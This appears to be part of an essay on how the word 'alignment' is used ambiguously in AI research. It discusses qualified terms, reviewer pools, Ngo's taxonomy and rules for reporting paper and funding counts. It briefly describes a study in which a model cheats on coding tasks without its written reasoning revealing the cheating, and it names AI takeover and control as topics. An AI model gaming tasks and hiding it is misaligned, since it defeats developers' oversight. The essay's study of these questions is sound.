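Adopting new names is a coordination problem. *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on misleading terms in the field, describes how hard it is to avoid familiar words when friends use them and a substitute would derail the conversation. The first people to switch face this difficulty, but the benefit comes only after many others have switched. Researchers also have good reason to keep the old term in their abstracts so that readers can find their papers.

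A name that catches on may stay precise only while people have little to gain from using it. When one forum post suggested the term "AI accidents", a commenter warned that computer science departments would relabel their work to win any new money, as chemists had done with "nanotechnology" in the 2000s.

### Qualified names

Adding a few words to "alignment" is easier than replacing it. Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

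1. Keep policy aims, such as protecting human work, apart from the properties of models that an experiment studies.
2. Acknowledge differences in method, including how speculative each concern is.
3. State what the research aligns with what, and give different kinds of alignment research separate conference tracks and reviewers.
4. Use qualified terms, including names for the proxies that experiments measure.
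5. Explain the different meanings to policymakers and the public.

On the second point, they argue that the difference is one of degree. Predicting an AI takeover is speculative, but so is predicting how a biased system will affect society, and even a benchmark score is uncertain evidence of what a model can do.

Stating what is aligned with what works well for the three test papers:

| Paper | What it aligns | With what | Alignment proxy |
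|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | English word vectors | Vectors of the Italian translations | Accuracy on a translation benchmark |
| InstructGPT | A model's replies | The preferences of contractors and researchers | How often contractors prefer the replies |
| Hidden intent | A model's conduct in coding tasks | The developer's wish that it solve them honestly | Cheating that its written reasoning does not reveal |

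A reader who saw these entries would be unlikely to add the three papers into a single count. Each entry takes about a sentence to write, and a researcher can write one without waiting for others to agree on a term.

Short qualified labels are riskier because they may already have another meaning. For research on takeover, Jha and colleagues suggest "Preference Alignment", meaning that an AI has something like preferences and that these are desirable by some standard. But Alibaba already uses the phrase to refer to its users' preferences, so a literature search for it would mix the two kinds of work the qualifier was supposed to separate.

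People can also apply a fixed definition inconsistently. In *What is AI alignment?*, Jones (2024) explains that BlueDot Impact's alignment course uses "alignment" to mean making AI systems try to do what their creators intend, which is intent alignment. One of the article's examples of misalignment is an image generator that exacerbates stereotypes. Under Christiano's distinction, this counts as misalignment only if the system could have avoided the stereotypes and was not trying to.

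The EU's 2025 code of practice comes closest to official use of qualified terms, with separate entries for human intent and human values. It appeared before Jha and colleagues published their recommendations, so it did not adopt them. No standards body seems to have settled on a single meaning of "alignment".

### Separate reviewers

The proposal for separate reviewers is the most contentious of the five recommendations, and Jha and colleagues don't list it in their abstract. They argue that the research communities are distinct and probably have different expertise. They cite Roytburg and Miller as finding that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side, but that study measured co-authorship, not citations.

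A specialist in deceptive AI would probably be better at spotting a flaw in the experiment on hidden intent than a specialist in fairness would. But the weakest step in using that experiment as evidence about AI takeover is the inference from today's models to far more capable ones, and reviewers who already accept that inference are the least likely to challenge it.

Separate pools would also encourage authors to choose a track by how likely its reviewers were to accept their paper. Suppose reviewers in a takeover track accept 20% of papers on RLHF and those in an instruction-following track accept 35%. Authors would learn to submit to the second track even when their work was mainly about hidden goals. Counts of takeover research based on track names would then be too low.

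Separation could also discourage useful collaboration. Critch and Krueger call the overlap between existential safety and present-day problems "a feature, not a bug", because it gives researchers with different concerns something to work on together. Roytburg and Miller want to bring the two communities closer, but Jha and colleagues think the conceptual differences should be made clearer first. Jha and colleagues also do not want conferences to treat the three categories in their own proposal as the only possible ones.

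A conference could instead choose most of a paper's reviewers for their knowledge of its subject and choose one from a different part of the field. It could test this by sending the same hundred papers to both kinds of panel and comparing the errors they catch. There is no clear case of a conference or journal dividing alignment submissions in the way Jha and colleagues suggest.

### Definitions by kind of research

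*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that grantmakers fund AI safety as an area without consensus on what makes a topic part of it. People often ask whether research makes AI safer or more capable. Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but research badly.

Researchers can rarely predict what a discovery will be good for. RLHF makes models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for catching a model's errors can also improve its training data. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

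Ngo adds that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to carry over to general AI. Ngo calls this "applications research" and says that ignoring it makes some comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

Ngo would sort research by two features. One is whether it deals with a model's average behaviour or with its worst, which may be rare and hidden. The other is whether it tries to make something work, to describe behaviour, or to understand the cognition that produces the behaviour. The table gives Ngo's examples:

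| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Research near the bottom right corner counts as alignment, and research near the top left counts as capabilities. The work on word vectors is probably applications research, so it belongs in neither corner. InstructGPT is next to the capabilities corner. The study of hidden intent would fit best under scalable oversight or control, which are nearer to the alignment corner.

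This separates the test papers better than "aimability" does, but it gives a spectrum, so a count requires a cut-off. As a rough illustration, each topic could get one point for every step down or to the right of "scaling". Agent foundations would get 4 points and RLHF would get 1. A cut-off of 4 would include one of the nine topics, 3 would include three, and 2 would include six. Ngo acknowledges that placing each topic is subjective and expects the placements to change. For example, research on adversarial attacks used to be mainly about fooling image classifiers and now includes jailbreaks.

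A reviewer of the post broadly agreed with Ngo but wanted to change the axes. The reviewer found "worst case" unclear unless one says which cases one is averaging over, and preferred to ask whether a method works only if people can fix each failure, or is good enough for situations where even one failure is unacceptable. The reviewer also thought that studying a model's insides can be superficial, as when someone adjusts a setting and only reports that performance rose. Finally, alignment involves people as well as machines, and people are often confused about what they want. Ngo's table has no obvious place for research on that confusion.

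A taxonomy that a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted in 2025 sorts technical safety research by subject instead. It files the same papers quite differently:

| Paper | Ngo's table | 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | Applications research | No matching category |
| InstructGPT | Engineering, next to the capabilities corner | Value learning and specification |
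| Hidden intent | Scalable oversight or AI control | Reward hacking, deceptive alignment or chain-of-thought monitoring |
| A theorem about how rational agents decide | Agent foundations, in the alignment corner | Agent foundations, in the same group as formal verification |

The taxonomy's first group contains value learning, scalable oversight, deceptive alignment and several related subjects, so a person counting papers might reasonably treat that group as "alignment". In an archive with 40 papers on RLHF and 5 on agent foundations, that person would count 40 papers, and someone who used Ngo's corner would count 5.

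Delaney and colleagues put research on overseeing stronger models in the same category as RLHF, while the 2025 taxonomy has a separate heading for each. None of these schemes is wrong, but readers can't compare their category totals without reclassifying the papers.

### Rules for reporting a count

People who disagree about definitions can still agree on what a count should disclose. Delaney and colleagues have already published their list of papers, the 2026 conference count has a public rubric, and ETO publishes its labels. Publishing both the rubric and the label for each item lets other people apply their own definition without starting again.

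Each item should also be allowed several labels. Suppose that among 100 papers, 30 concern post-training and 25 concern takeover, including 10 that concern both. If each paper can have only one label, the count for takeover could fall to 15. With several labels, the counts would be 30 and 25, and 45 papers would have at least one of the two labels.

Two people should label at least a sample independently, and report more than how often they agree. If almost nothing is relevant, they can agree most of the time by rejecting nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

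$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people each label 5 of 100 papers as takeover research, and only one paper is on both lists. They agree on 92 papers, because both reject 91. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. If each had labelled 50 papers as takeover research and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. In the first case, the two people have hardly any shared idea of what takeover research is.

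The following template could accompany a count of papers or a funding tally. The example is an invented tally of grants.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Source, years and number | 200 grants from three named funders in 2025, worth $50 million |
| Selection | Search terms, and whether "alignment" was one | Every AI grant on the funders' lists, with no keyword search |
| Narrow total | Definition and amount | Takeover avoidance: $10 million (20%) |
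| Broad total | Definition and amount | All work meant to make AI safer, fairer or more helpful: $30 million (60%) |
| Disputed items | Where they went, and how much they matter | 12 post-training grants worth $8 million, in the broad total only |
| Overlap | Rules for multiple labels and double counting | 25 grants have several labels; each dollar counts once per total; the tally omits $2 million in regrants |
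| Agreement | Who labelled the items, and kappa | Two people labelled every grant: 0.71 for the narrow total, 0.84 for the broad one |
| Effect of the word | Change when a plain description replaces "alignment" | The narrow total falls by $1 million |
| Files | Where readers can find the rubric and labels | A public spreadsheet with both people's labels |

Only the "effect of the word" entry measures how the word "alignment" itself affects the total. The audit of grant summaries proposed earlier would supply this figure. The other entries record choices that would affect the total whatever terms were used.

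If the three test papers were grants, the word-vector paper would count toward neither the broad nor the narrow total, the hidden-intent study would count toward both, and InstructGPT would count toward the broad total and appear on the list of disputed items. Someone who thought InstructGPT was relevant to takeover could add it to the narrow total.

Every announcement of the result should give both totals in the same sentence, for example "$10 million for preventing AI takeover, out of $30 million for AI safety in a broad sense". A definition further down is easy to miss, as in Semafor's article about ETO's figures.

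The main drawback is the time labelling takes. If two people each read and label every grant, at ten minutes per grant, 200 grants would take them a combined 67 hours or so. Labelling ETO's 45,000 articles in the same way would take 15,000 hours, so a count of that size would have to rely on a classifier. Two people could label a random sample of 300 articles in about 100 combined hours and publish their labels beside the classifier's.
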